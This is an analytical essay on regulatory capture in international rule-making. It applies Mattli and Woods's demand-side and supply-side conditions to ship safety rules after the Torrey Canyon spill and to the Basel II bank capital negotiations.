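# Demand-side and supply-side conditions for capture in global regulatory institutions

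## What regulatory capture is, and how rules are made between countries

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules that govern it away from the public interest and toward its own. Most scholarship on it concerns national agencies, such as those that supervise banks or license drugs. But governments also make rules together in committees, summits and international organisations, and industries lobby there too. In 2009 the political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods set out the conditions for capture in international rule-making. The demand-side conditions concern how hard society presses for better rules, and the supply-side conditions concern how open and accountable the rule-making body is. Applying these conditions requires knowing what capture is and what would prove it, and scholars disagree on both.

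### The stages of regulation, and soft law

Regulation includes both making rules for firms and getting firms to follow them. It has five stages: agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement. Suppose several governments want to cut pollution from cargo ships. Somebody first has to get the subject onto a meeting's agenda (agenda-setting). Delegates then bargain over a pollution limit and when it takes effect (negotiation). Each government writes the limit into its own law (implementation), port inspectors take fuel samples (monitoring), and a port authority fines or detains ships that exceed the limit (enforcement).

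An international forum usually handles only the early stages of regulation. National authorities do most of the rest, so an industry that loses the negotiation abroad can try again at home, over the wording of the national law or the number of inspectors. Pagliari (2012), in *How Can We Mitigate Capture in Financial Regulation?*, reports the political economist Andrew Walter's view that implementation suits organised interests better than rule-writing does, because it takes longer, is more complex and is less visible. Walter also suspects that an industry that presses less at one of these stages presses harder at the other. If he is right, a rule negotiated with little industry influence may still be weakened during implementation.

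Much of what international forums produce is soft law, meaning standards, codes and principles that governments or firms may adopt but that are not legally binding. A parliament may still copy a code's definitions into a statute, and a large customer may insist that its suppliers follow the code. A firm that gets its preferred wording into a code early might therefore see it in several national laws years later, without having lobbied any of the parliaments.

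### Two definitions of capture

The public-interest theory holds that governments regulate to fix problems that markets leave unsolved, such as smoke, unsafe medicines or a monopolist's prices. The economist George Stigler attacked this theory in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The usual explanation is that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with a little. Suppose a rule is worth ten million dollars to each of five firms and costs each of fifty million customers one dollar. The firms will hire lawyers to secure the rule, which most customers will never hear of.

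Later economists allowed for several groups seeking influence at once and for officials with their own aims. But Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the view that policy is for sale persisted, and that too many researchers set out to confirm it. Under their narrower definition, regulation is captured, in law or in application, when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests by the intent and action of the industry itself.

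Proving capture takes three things. First, whoever alleges it must say what the public interest required, specifically enough that a critic could show the account to be wrong. Second, they must show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted. Third, they must show that the industry intended this shift and acted on that intent, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Hardly any case fully meets this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, but even there they find proof of industry action and intent elusive. They accept that so high a standard may cause scholars to miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common.

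In *Capture in Financial Regulation*, Lawrence Baxter (2011), a law professor and former bank executive, defines capture as influence by one sector that has grown out of proportion to the "balance of interests" that the founders of the regulatory system intended. Pagliari points out that this definition avoids the problem of identifying the public interest, which can be hard in finance. The public wants both safe banks and a steady supply of credit, and a rule that helps with one may hurt the other. Baxter's definition also doesn't require proof of intent or of a bad rule. It does require establishing what balance the founders intended and showing that some group's actual influence exceeds it. A statute may record that balance, but an informal gathering of ministers may never have had one.

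The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts. According to Baxter's *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks in the United States, is specifically directed to favour the industry it charters. If banks press the Office for a decision that helps them and harms the public, Carpenter and Moss could call the result capture, while on Baxter's definition the banks may have no more influence than the founders intended. Or suppose that company engineers come to outnumber everyone else on a standards committee, contrary to the original plan, and the committee then writes a good standard. That would be capture on Baxter's definition but not on Carpenter and Moss's.

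When judging rules, it seems better to reserve the word "capture" for Carpenter and Moss's sense, which ties it to a loss for the public. Disproportionate influence is still worth watching because it often comes before capture, and outsiders have some chance of seeing it.

### Weak rules, missing rules and strict rules

People tend to picture a captured regulator as a lax one. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement made less strict than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. Sometimes this removes a rule altogether. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal agencies, including the Comptroller's Office, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally chartered banks and savings institutions. Carpenter and Moss cite this as an example of regulators undoing regulation by redrawing boundaries, but they discuss it as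 plausible rather than proven capture.

The scholars who developed capture theory in the middle of the twentieth century worried about established firms that wanted regulation, because licences and costly requirements keep newcomers out. Hardy's *Regulatory Capture in Banking* shows that a captured bank regulator may likewise impose very tight and expensive requirements. So the strictness of a rule is weak evidence of who wanted it. A large company that calls for tough licensing may be sincere, or may know that its smaller rivals cannot afford the licence, and the text of the rule will look the same either way.

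Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it "weak" when industry influence has reduced the benefits of a regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and "strong" when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced wholesale. They expect weak capture to be fairly common, and they object to treating any sign of capture as a reason to deregulate, a habit they trace to Stigler. When capture is corrosive, deregulation may be what the industry wanted.

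### What does not show capture

A bad outcome doesn't prove capture, because regulators also make mistakes, run out of money, or drift. Asking who gained doesn't help much either, since every regulation moves money from some people to others. The economist Roger Noll warned that a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is almost certain to succeed.

It is easy to infer capture wrongly when firms stop challenging a rule. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the US workplace safety agency's cotton-dust rules once they complied with them. He presumed that the firms now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also go unchallenged because of inertia, because American political institutions make any change difficult, or because the public broadly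 supports it. They are just as sceptical about an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, since it would come to take the railroads' view as it aged. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it establishes only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

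Industry's participation in regulatory discussions is even weaker evidence of capture, because regulators often need what firms know about their products and risks. Baxter finds it hard to imagine bank supervision without constant contact between supervisors and banks, and says that some degree of capture in finance is inevitable and perhaps even desirable. That claim makes sense only if capture is defined in terms of influence, since nobody could want capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Baxter sees a problem when one legitimate party's influence gets out of balance with the others'.

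There are signs of such an imbalance. Pagliari reports a survey of responses to public consultations on financial rules, in which trade unions, consumer groups, other non-governmental organisations and research institutions made up less than 10% of respondents. This is good evidence about who takes part, but not about whether the rules were worse as a result. Risk factors of this kind do not always have the expected effect. According to Pagliari, the evidence is mixed on whether the "revolving door", through which officials leave for jobs in the firms they used to supervise, makes them lenient toward future employers, and some researchers have found that the officials whom industry hires are often those who were tougher supervisors.

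An industry can also influence regulators without job offers or threats. The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them, or move in the same social circles. This plausibly happens in international committees of specialists who have known one another for years. Carpenter and Moss accept that capture can happen this way but require the same standard of proof as for other kinds. They count a change in prevailing ideas as capture only if it harmed the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about.

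The conditions for capture show only how exposed a forum is, that is, how little stands in an industry's way if it tries to bend the rules. A closed, secretive forum that the public ignores may still write good rules, because its officials are conscientious or because no firm has applied pressure, and an open forum may still give in. Outsiders can often assess exposure from membership lists, published minutes and press coverage. Proving capture is harder, because evidence of what a company intended is mostly in the company's own files.

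### The dispute over global rules

Whether rule-making between countries is especially prone to capture or offers an escape from it was already disputed before Mattli and Woods wrote. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has long held that special interests in rich countries write the global rules. *The Globalization of Our Discontent* (Stiglitz 2017) makes this argument again about trade. Stiglitz argues that American negotiators got most of what they wanted, but that corporations had set their agenda "behind closed doors". In his view, the result harmed workers and ordinary citizens in rich and poor countries alike. His most concrete example is a type of clause that entitles foreign investors to compensation when a new regulation cuts into their profits, however desirable the regulation, a right that investors inside the United States don't have.

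Stiglitz is alleging capture in the full sense, including intent. He cites more than 25 years of watching trade negotiations and argues that such clauses are hard to explain unless corporations wanted them. That argument infers motives from outcomes, which is the step Carpenter and Moss distrust most.

Jagdish Bhagwati, a trade economist and Stiglitz's colleague at Columbia University, disagrees about who holds the power. Bhagwati (2002) argues that critics grossly exaggerate the strength of corporations, since even large ones undercut one another, and that competition between firms and between nations often weakens their political power too. In *Anti-globalization*, Bhagwati (2004) adds that countries often open their markets because they have concluded that protectionism is costly for them, not because an international body forced them to. He worries about protectionist lobbyists in rich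 countries who cry "unfair trade" to keep out imports from poor ones.

Some international lawyers share that worry about lobbies at home and see treaties as a remedy. *Two Perspectives on International Trade Agreements* (2004) describes this as the commitment approach, in which a government signs an agreement to restrict its own future choices. One reason is pressure from organised interest groups. A minister who has promised other countries to keep a tariff low can tell domestic steelmakers that the government is not free to raise it. Another reason is that a treaty makes a government's plans easier to believe. If a government merely announces that it will end an industry's protection in five years, the firms may put off modernising because they expect it to relent, and it then faces the same pleas when the five years are up.

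Neither side's argument settles the matter for global rules in general. Competition may keep companies from dominating one another, but they can still lobby together. Carpenter and Moss think firms can unite comparatively easily behind a call for lighter regulation, since it saves all of them money. The commitment argument depends on who shaped the commitment. A treaty can free a minister from pressure by steelmakers and still reflect the wishes of exporters or investors who influenced the negotiators. Stiglitz is probably right about some forums and the lawyers about others, so it would be useful to know what distinguishes them.

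That question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), on which governments have begun to cooperate through several international groups. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, consists mostly of rich democracies. It studies economic policy and agrees standards among its members. The G7 is an informal club of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Their leaders meet every year, and the European Union also takes part. The network of AI safety institutes links government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. The earliest of these bodies date from 2023.

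## 2009: Mattli and Woods set out the conditions for capture

If Stiglitz is right about some international forums and his critics are right about others, some difference between the forums must explain it. Mattli and Woods (2009) tried to identify that difference in *The Politics of Global Regulation*. Both were political scientists at Oxford, and they edited the book, which has ten other contributors. Their opening chapter, "In Whose Benefit?", sets out the framework, and later chapters apply it to subjects such as human rights, finance and shipping.

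Mattli and Woods think capture is easier at the global level than the national level, because many global institutions are less transparent than national ones, and journalists and public officials do less to hold them to account. Their publisher presented the book as a warning to anyone who would leave technocrats to regulate "with as little oversight as possible".

Mattli and Woods call the opposite of capture common interest regulation, meaning rules that serve broad public purposes. Deciding which rules do so is as hard here as it was for Carpenter and Moss. One group of international lawyers, who work on what they call global administrative law, judge by procedure and consider a rule to be in the public interest if everyone it is likely to affect had a voice in making it. Mattli and Woods share much of this outlook, but they deny that good procedure is enough, because an open meeting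 does little for people who have never heard of it or have nobody to send. Lall (2009) explains their position in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*, which both of them commented on in draft.

This claim risks being circular. If common interest regulation means rules that came out of an open process with broad participation, then openness and participation produce it by definition. To test the claim, one has to judge the rules by something other than how governments made them, such as how much oil spills from tankers.

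### The supply side: extensive and limited settings

On the supply side, Mattli and Woods call an institutional setting "extensive" if it has open forums, due process, several points of access and some form of oversight. A "limited" setting is exclusive, closed and secretive.

In the cargo ship example, suppose that people who live near a port would benefit from a strict pollution limit. In a limited setting, officials from a dozen governments meet in private, advised by engineers from the shipping companies, and publish no agenda or minutes. The residents learn of the limit when their own government announces it. By then, no minister will reopen an agreement between twelve countries for one neighbourhood.

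In an extensive setting, due process roughly means that the committee publishes a draft, accepts comments from anyone and has to give reasons when it rejects them. Residents who fail to persuade the committee can turn to their national delegation or a later meeting of the full membership. A few years later, an outside body can ask whether the limit has reduced pollution and demand an explanation if it hasn't.

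Shipowners can use all these openings too, and they have staff whose job is to attend. Extra points of access therefore help the public only if somebody uses them on its behalf. This is one reason Mattli and Woods also examine the demand side.

A forum also needs different abilities at different stages. In *The Governance Triangle*, another chapter of the book, Abbott and Snidal (2009) examine standards that governments, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) write separately or together. They look for four competences: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity, meaning the practical ability to carry out a rule. Negotiation requires people who can speak for those affected and people who understand the technology. Implementation depends heavily on operational capacity, and firms have most of that, since the shipowner has to refit the ship. Monitoring requires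 independence, which a company inspecting itself lacks.

Abbott and Snidal conclude that no single kind of organisation has all four competences, so schemes that combine several kinds have an advantage. Their point also makes it harder to judge a forum as a whole, because its suitability can vary by task. A company engineer who is valuable on a drafting committee may be out of place on an inspection team, and an organisation that negotiates in the open may still leave enforcement to people the industry can easily influence.

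### The demand side: information, interests and ideas

Mattli and Woods think that societal pressure for change needs information, organised interests and shared ideas to be effective, and is likely to fail if any of them is missing.

People who lose out under the existing rules need to know how capture harms society and what is on the international agenda. An accident can make the harm obvious within a day, but the agenda is harder to see. People in a fishing village may know what an oil spill did to them but not that a subcommittee abroad will soon settle the rules on tanker design. If only the big companies have such information, because they are better organised or know the regulators personally, they will easily get the outcome they want.

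Well-informed people may still do nothing, because each of them has too little at stake to justify the effort. Mattli and Woods therefore look for "entrepreneurs" who supply technical expertise, money and an organisation through which others can act. An entrepreneur may be a government official, a campaign group or a company that the existing rules hurt, such as a customer of the regulated industry, a newcomer that the rules shut out, or a firm that faces stricter law at home than its foreign rivals do. American exporters were in that last position after 1977, when Congress made it a crime for them to bribe foreign officials. Competitors elsewhere could still pay bribes, and in some countries could claim them as tax deductions. American firms thus had a commercial reason to want the same ban for everyone, and in 1997 the members of the OECD signed a convention against foreign bribery.

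Companies are useful allies because they have money and know the industry. But they have their own reasons for joining, and may leave once they get what they want.

The last requirement is a common idea of how to regulate. After an oil spill, coastal towns want clean beaches, insurers want fewer claims and seafarers want safer ships. They agree that something must change, but this gives a negotiator no text to propose. If they can unite behind one scheme, such as letting every port inspect every ship that enters, they become a coalition. Otherwise the industry can offer each of them something different and leave the main rule alone. In *Book Review*, an assessment of the volume, Tok (2012) adds that on Mattli and Woods's account, such ideas also have to work through existing institutions that people find credible.

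### Four predicted outcomes

Combining the two sides gives four possible outcomes.

| | Weak demand | Broad demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited setting** (exclusive, closed, secretive) | Lasting capture | Protest and partial concessions |
| **Extensive setting** (open, with due process and oversight) | De facto capture | Common interest regulation |

In lasting capture, only the industry has access to the regulators, and nobody outside knows enough to object. The arrangement can go on for decades because there is no pressure for change from either the demand side or the supply side.

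De facto capture is less obvious because the forum's procedures look sound. It publishes drafts and invites comments, but nearly all the comments come from the industry. The consultations on financial rules that Pagliari describes come close to this pattern, with few responses from consumer groups and unions. De facto capture is probably the most useful part of the framework, since it explains why a regulator can adopt every recommended procedural reform and still produce much the same rules.

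When demand is broad but the setting is limited, people protest outside a forum they cannot enter. The regulators or the firms make some concessions to quieten them but keep control of the details. The dispute over patents on AIDS medicines can illustrate this, although the two scholars who argued about it wrote two years before Mattli and Woods published. In the 1990s governments wrote strong patent protection into the agreements that created the World Trade Organization. Campaigners including Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières then fought for exceptions so that poor countries could get cheaper drugs, and in 2001 the organisation's members adopted a declaration in favour of flexibility on public health.

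In the 2007 essay *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, the political scientist Drezner calls the effect of such campaigns ephemeral. The United States and the European Union later narrowed the exception, and the United States signed separate trade deals with stricter patent terms. Ann Florini, in a reply to Drezner, notes that the drug companies dropped a legal case against South Africa, Glaxo handed the rights to its AIDS medicines to a South African manufacturer, and Merck offered deep discounts in many developing countries. Both accounts fit the prediction of partial concessions, but they differ over how much the concessions were worth, which the table does not cover.

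Common interest regulation requires both an extensive setting and broad demand. Even then it is only likely, because a well-organised public can be wrong about what would help it.

Real forums fall somewhere between the table's extremes and shift over time, but the table shows only a single point in time. Lall's main amendment is that whoever reaches the negotiators first gains an advantage that later arrivals find hard to undo.

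### Shipping after the *Torrey Canyon*

Ship safety shows how an industry's position in the table can change. The book's chapter on the subject, *Racing to the Top . . . at Last* (Barrows 2009), treats it as a case of long-delayed improvement.

In the 1960s shipping was close to lasting capture. On the high seas a ship is subject to the law of the country that registers it, its flag state. American owners began to register ships in Panama after the First World War to escape American rules, and in Liberia as well after the Second. These "flags of convenience" offered low taxes and let owners hire cheap crews from anywhere. A government that earns money by attracting ships has little reason to regulate them strictly.

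The United Nations agency for shipping, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), did little to balance this. Its founding treaty reserved at least eight of the fourteen seats on its safety committee for the largest ship-owning nations. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that registered tonnage determined which nations those were, so the committee should have included Liberia and Panama. Countries with a long coast and few ships had no similar guarantee, and hardly anyone outside the trade had reason to think about tankers.

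On 18 March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, one of the first supertankers, ran onto a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil. The spill was the largest the world had seen. According to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*, the Liberian government set up a board of investigation because the ship was Liberian, although the oil came ashore in Britain and France. People seeking compensation generally had to prove that the shipowner had been negligent, according to *Our History*, published by ITOPF, which tanker owners founded in 1968.

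The disaster supplied the missing information, at least about costs. The first results look like partial concessions. Tanker owners drew up a voluntary agreement to compensate victims of oil pollution and set up ITOPF to run it. The scheme paid for real damage and lasted until 1997, but the owners had written its terms, and it did nothing directly to make tankers safer. Governments also moved quickly at first. In May 1967, within two months of the wreck, the IMO proposed changes to the design and operation of ships at an extraordinary meeting. The shipping news service Marine Link traces MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships, directly to that meeting. But governments did not adopt MARPOL until 1973. They had to revise it in 1978, after another run of tanker accidents, and it took effect only in 1983.

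Meanwhile, observers from industry, trade unions and environmental organisations began working alongside national delegations at the IMO. Governments also changed how they amend its treaties. Under the older method, an amendment bound only the countries that ratified it, so a flag state could stall by doing nothing. Under "tacit acceptance", a technical amendment takes effect by a set date unless enough governments object, and it can be in force within about a year.

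The most important new point of access was the port. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off France and caused another enormous spill, and in 1982 port authorities in western Europe agreed to inspect foreign ships jointly and share their findings. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship whatever flag it flies. IMO treaties now require ports to apply the rules even to ships from countries that never signed them, so that registering in such a country brings no advantage. After the tankers *Erika* and *Prestige* sank in 1999 and 2002, the European Union tightened port inspections again. It also pressed for single-hulled tankers to be replaced sooner, and the IMO brought its own timetable forward.

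Insurers were among the private entrepreneurs. Shipowners get most of their liability cover from mutual associations called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which together insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A club can send its own surveyor aboard, charge more for a risky ship, and refuse to pay if the ship did not meet international standards. It can also set stricter standards than the treaties do. The clubs therefore have power over owners that the IMO has never had, and a financial reason to use it, because members share the cost of each other's wrecks.

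Shipowners own the mutual insurance clubs. Mutual insurance does little by itself to raise standards, since an owner with good cover may take less care and the worst owners want cover most. The clubs accepted compulsory insurance only reluctantly. Insurers helped to enforce higher standards once these existed, but it would be too generous to say they represented the public. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents seafarers' unions, had a clearer motive. It presses owners who use flags of convenience to sign collective agreements on pay and conditions, and ships without an agreement risk a boycott. Its inspectors also pass information to port authorities.

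Major oil spills have become much rarer since the late 1970s. IMO's *50 years working together against oil pollution from ships* credits cooperation between government and industry. That is unsurprising, because IMO organised the exhibition with ITOPF and had support from associations of shipowners, insurers and oil companies. Better navigation equipment would have prevented some accidents under any rules. Still, the fall in spills is evidence that avoids the circularity, because it reflects what happened at sea rather than how open the meetings were.

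Enforcement is still weak. The IMO cannot punish anyone. Flag states keep the main responsibility for their ships, and many of those with open registries lack the staff and the will to police them. Many flag states also delegate safety surveys to classification societies, private bodies that sell other services to the same shipowners. Compulsory IMO audits of member states began only in 2016. The economist Guillaume Vuillemey finds that shipping companies increasingly put each vessel in a separate subsidiary, use flags of convenience, and switch to a special "last-voyage" flag before scrapping a ship. His statistical tests suggest that escaping responsibility is a dominant motive.

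The writing of ship safety rules has come to resemble common interest regulation, but enforcement by some flag states remains closer to what it was before 1967. Nearly every advance followed a wreck, and demand-side pressure was much weaker between wrecks.

### The rival explanation: powerful states

A skeptic of the framework could explain the shipping case differently. Britain, France and later the European Union suffered the spills, and they used their control of ports that shipowners needed to get stricter rules. On this account, the size of their markets explains the stricter rules, and the openness of the IMO mattered little.

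In Drezner's general theory, governments with large home markets, which in 2007 meant the United States and the European Union, write the rules that others follow. If the two agree, the world gets effective regulation, and if they disagree it gets rival standards, as it did for genetically modified crops. Whether they agree depends on how much each would lose by changing its existing rules. Campaign groups and small countries can affect the process but have little lasting influence on the result, because the great powers can always move the matter to another forum. When the International Telecommunication Union seemed an awkward place to govern the internet, they gave the task to a new private body.

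Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, develops a related argument about finance, where the United States and the United Kingdom dominate. After a dominant centre adopts a new rule, the outcome depends on whether regulators elsewhere have a reason to copy it and whether the centre suffers if they don't. Banks that want to look sound have a reason to match American capital standards. A small banking centre that profits from money laundering does not want to copy American laws against it, so the dominant countries apply political pressure.

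Mattli and Woods openly recognise how much regulatory capacity stays with powerful states and sectional interests, as a review of their book in Times Higher Education notes. But they object that knowing which state won does not show who inside that state benefited. An American victory may benefit the American public, or five American companies that told the negotiators what to ask for. Drezner and Simmons mostly take a government's aims as given, while a theory of capture has to explain how the government came to have them.

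Florini uses the patent rules to make the same point. Drawing on the work of the political scientist Susan Sell, she says that a handful of very large American corporations began the campaign. They won over the American trade negotiators, then went to Europe and urged companies there to lobby their own governments. By the time the great powers imposed the rules on everyone else, firms had already determined what those powers wanted. This is good evidence that state power and industry influence can operate together, though one case can't show how often they do.

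Drezner has a better counterexample in the financial codes that followed the crises of the 1990s. American and European officials wrote these largely in a small club, the Financial Stability Forum, without a large public movement behind them. Capture would be expected under the table's conditions, yet the standards were stringent, and banks in rich countries were, in his words, "hardly overjoyed". Mattli and Woods could reply that we can't tell who gains from rules by how strict they are. By Drezner's own account, financial firms in developing countries faced the heaviest adjustment costs, and those countries had no seat in the forum. Even so, the rich-country banks' displeasure is hard to reconcile with a simple account of capture, and the case suggests that governments sometimes want strict rules for reasons of their own.

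Forum-shopping is a further difficulty because, if powerful governments choose where to make a rule, a limited setting may reflect who is in charge more than it affects the outcome. Miles Kahler and David Lake bring firms into this argument in the book's closing chapter. They ask why countries have given supranational bodies so little authority and, according to Times Higher Education's summary, answer that government within national borders remains dominant. One alternative to a supranational body is a network, in which national regulators keep their powers and coordinate informally with their counterparts abroad. Firms that have already captured their regulator at home will prefer a network because it leaves decisions with officials they can influence. A new international authority would have its own staff, who might listen to other people.

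If Kahler and Lake are right, domestic capture can produce a closed international forum, and opening that forum to observers may achieve little because the important decisions are still made in national capitals. But governments also use informal networks because they are quick and cheap and parliaments don't have to ratify anything, so not every such network is the work of captured regulators.

### Four conditions for rating a forum

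Mattli and Woods built their framework to explain outcomes, and using it to compare forums requires some simplification. Four conditions cover most of the framework, two on the demand side and two on the supply side. A forum's exposure on each can be low, medium or high.

| Condition | What it takes from Mattli and Woods | Exposure is high when | Exposure is low when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (supply) | Open forums, several points of access, the right to be heard | Only governments and invited firms take part | Other groups enter from the start on equal terms |
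| Oversight (supply) | Oversight mechanisms, published records and reasons | Records are secret and nobody outside can demand answers | Records are public and somebody can review decisions |
| Salience (demand) | Partly information and partly organised interests | Only specialists follow the forum's rules | The public pays attention to them |
| Outside information (demand) | Information about the costs of the existing rules | Outsiders can check claims about the industry only against what firms disclose | Outsiders have independent evidence |

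Political scientists who studied finance after the 2008 crisis gave salience more weight than Mattli and Woods, who did not include it among their three demand conditions. Salience overlaps with information, since people learn from a shipwreck and are also alarmed by it, but either can exist without the other. The public may worry a great deal about an industry and have only the companies' word for what its products do. Or a regulator may publish an excellent database of ship inspections that nobody outside the trade opens.

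The table has no row for entrepreneurs or shared ideas because they are hard to score before a campaign begins. They matter most when salience is high, because they largely determine whether public alarm influences the people who write the rules.

In early 1967 tanker safety would have rated high on all four conditions. Today the IMO's rule-making probably rates medium on oversight and on access, since unions and environmental groups attend as observers but have no vote. Exposure on outside information is low compared with 1967, because port inspectors and unions board ships and see the conditions firsthand. Salience rises and falls with accidents, and there has not been a tanker spill on the scale of the *Torrey Canyon* for many years, so fewer people are likely to be paying attention.

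## Basel II, 1998–2004: the conditions tested on bank capital rules

In 2009, Ranjit Lall applied the framework from Mattli and Woods's book, published that year, to Basel II, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold against losses. He concluded that large international banks had captured it. Bank rules suit the framework because few people outside the industry follow them, although mistakes can cost the public a great deal. Other scholars have since studied the same negotiations and found that the banks lost more often than Lall's account suggests.

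### What a capital requirement does

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central bankers and bank supervisors who meet in Basel, Switzerland. Central bank governors set it up in 1974, after bank failures in Germany and New York showed that a crisis could cross borders. It had thirteen member countries while it negotiated Basel II, all in Europe or North America except Japan. Its standards are soft law, but more than 100 countries had implemented its first accord by the early 2000s, according to Lall (2014), in *The Distributional Consequences of International Finance*.

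A bank lends mostly borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. Capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to the shareholders, and it takes the first losses. The Committee's 1988 accord, Basel I, required banks to have capital worth 8% of their assets, after weighting each asset by its risk. As Lall (2012) explains in *From failure to failure*, an ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so a loan of 100 needed 8 of capital. With a weight of 50%, the same loan would need only 4.

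Suppose the borrower fails and the bank gets back 95 of the 100 it lent. With 8 of capital behind the loan, the shareholders absorb the whole loss of 5. With 4, they absorb 4, and the last 1 falls on the depositors or on a government that rescues them. But in a good year, the shareholders prefer to have less capital behind the loan. If the loan earns a profit of 1, the return is 12.5% on capital of 8 and 25% on capital of 4, before interest on the extra borrowing. A small cut in the risk weights can be worth billions to a bank with a very large loan book.

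Basel I's weights were crude. Banks had to hold as much capital against a loan to a blue-chip company as against a customer's overdraft, so they had a reason to pick the riskier, higher-interest loans within each category. They also moved loans off their books by securitisation, transferring them to a separate company that sold securities backed by the repayments, but often kept much of the risk. Capital levels, which had risen in the early 1990s, began to fall again.

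In September 1998 the Committee announced a review. Its first draft, of June 1999, said the new accord should at least maintain the overall level of capital in the system, continue to promote fair competition between banks, and cover risks more comprehensively. Basel II is an unusually good test because these aims let us judge the result by a standard the regulators chose themselves, without inferring the public interest from how open the meetings were. None of the three aims appears among the objectives of the final version, which the Committee published in June 2004.

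Basel II offered banks two main ways to calculate the capital they needed for loans. Under the standardised approach, a loan's risk weight depended largely on grades from credit rating agencies. Under the internal ratings-based approach, banks that qualified could use their own models. In the advanced version, a bank estimated how likely each borrower was to default, how much the borrower would then owe and how much of that the bank would lose. A Basel Committee formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement. If the bank's estimates halved a loan's risk weight, the capital required also halved, for example from 8% of the loan to 4%.

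Banks' estimates can be wrong even if nobody cheats. They are based mainly on past defaults, so a run of good years makes borrowers look safe. Loans that used to go bad at different times may go bad together in a crisis.

### Closed meetings and public drafts

Lall used process tracing. He reconstructed the negotiations from official papers, press reports and interviews with former Committee members, and checked whether each step the theory predicts had taken place.

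The setting was close to what Mattli and Woods call "limited". The Committee met four times a year in private and published no record of who attended or what they discussed. Subcommittees did much of the technical work, often with industry experts, and for years outsiders could not even learn the subcommittees' names. The only non-members with observer status were the European Commission and the European Central Bank. Large developing countries could speak through a liaison group but had no seat on the Committee.

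The Committee was also subject to little oversight. It answered to the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) rich countries, eight of whom had only a supporting role in supervising banks or none. Most Committee members worked for independent national agencies, and legislators had little control over them.

Still, the Committee published drafts for public comment in June 1999, January 2001 and April 2003 and ran three impact studies, according to the text of the accord reproduced by the information service Better Regulation. It posted the comments on its website, and Lall quotes many of them. Anyone could therefore object in writing, but only to a text that others had already drafted.

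### How the banks' own models got into the accord

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby for the world's largest banks, was involved long before there was a draft and had personal links with the Committee. Peter Cooke of the Bank of England helped found the IIF in 1983, while he was chairman of the Committee. In March 1995 a later chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, met the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, at a social occasion, and they agreed to start confidential discussions between banks and supervisors. William McDonough, who presided over most of the work on Basel II, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and was a friend of Dallara's.

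In November 1997, the IIF was pressing the Committee to recognise banks' own risk models, ten months before the Committee announced its review. The regulators had doubts. At a conference in September 1998, Bank of England economists warned of "significant hurdles". Two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems of large American banks were much less advanced than people had assumed. The June 1999 draft relied mainly on credit rating agencies and gave the banks' models a few paragraphs.

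The IIF continued its campaign with a technical report in February 2000 on how robust the models were. According to Lall, by the middle of that year every member of the Committee had come to accept the IIF's position, and the Committee's working group on credit risk was working informally with the IIF on the details. The second draft, published in January 2001, was 139 pages long and contained a full scheme for internal ratings. The IIF counted seven areas in which the Committee had taken its advice.

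Small banks and developing countries realised what was happening only when they read the 2001 draft. The Reserve Bank of India complained that banks in developing countries would face a "significant increase" in capital charges. China's central bank thought the proposals mainly suited large, complex banks in the G10. When five large developing countries protested at a private meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". The rules on credit risk changed little between the 2001 draft and the final accord.

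Lall found the same pattern in three other parts of the accord.

| Subject | The Committee's early proposal | What industry groups wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Weights based on outside credit ratings | Use of large banks' own models | Own models for banks that qualified |
| Credit derivatives | An extra capital charge | No extra charge | The Committee dropped the charge in 2001 |
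| Market risk (losses from price changes) | A standard method, proposed in 1993 | Use of banks' own models | Own models from 1996, kept in Basel II |
| Securitised loans | A 20% weight for the safest securities | Lower weights, more use of banks' own ratings | A 7% weight for the safest, at banks using the advanced approach |

A bank holding $100 of the safest securitised loans would have needed $1.60 of capital under the 1999 draft and $0.56 under the final rules. Banks lost heavily on this sort of asset in the crisis that began in 2007.

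The market risk models should have worried the Committee most, because they were failing while it was writing the first draft. Such a model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. In early 1999 Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported that its losses had exceeded this figure on five days in one quarter, when it should have expected fewer than one. The International Monetary Fund had criticised the models in December 1998 for neglecting extreme events. Lall found no sign that anybody on the Committee reconsidered the models.

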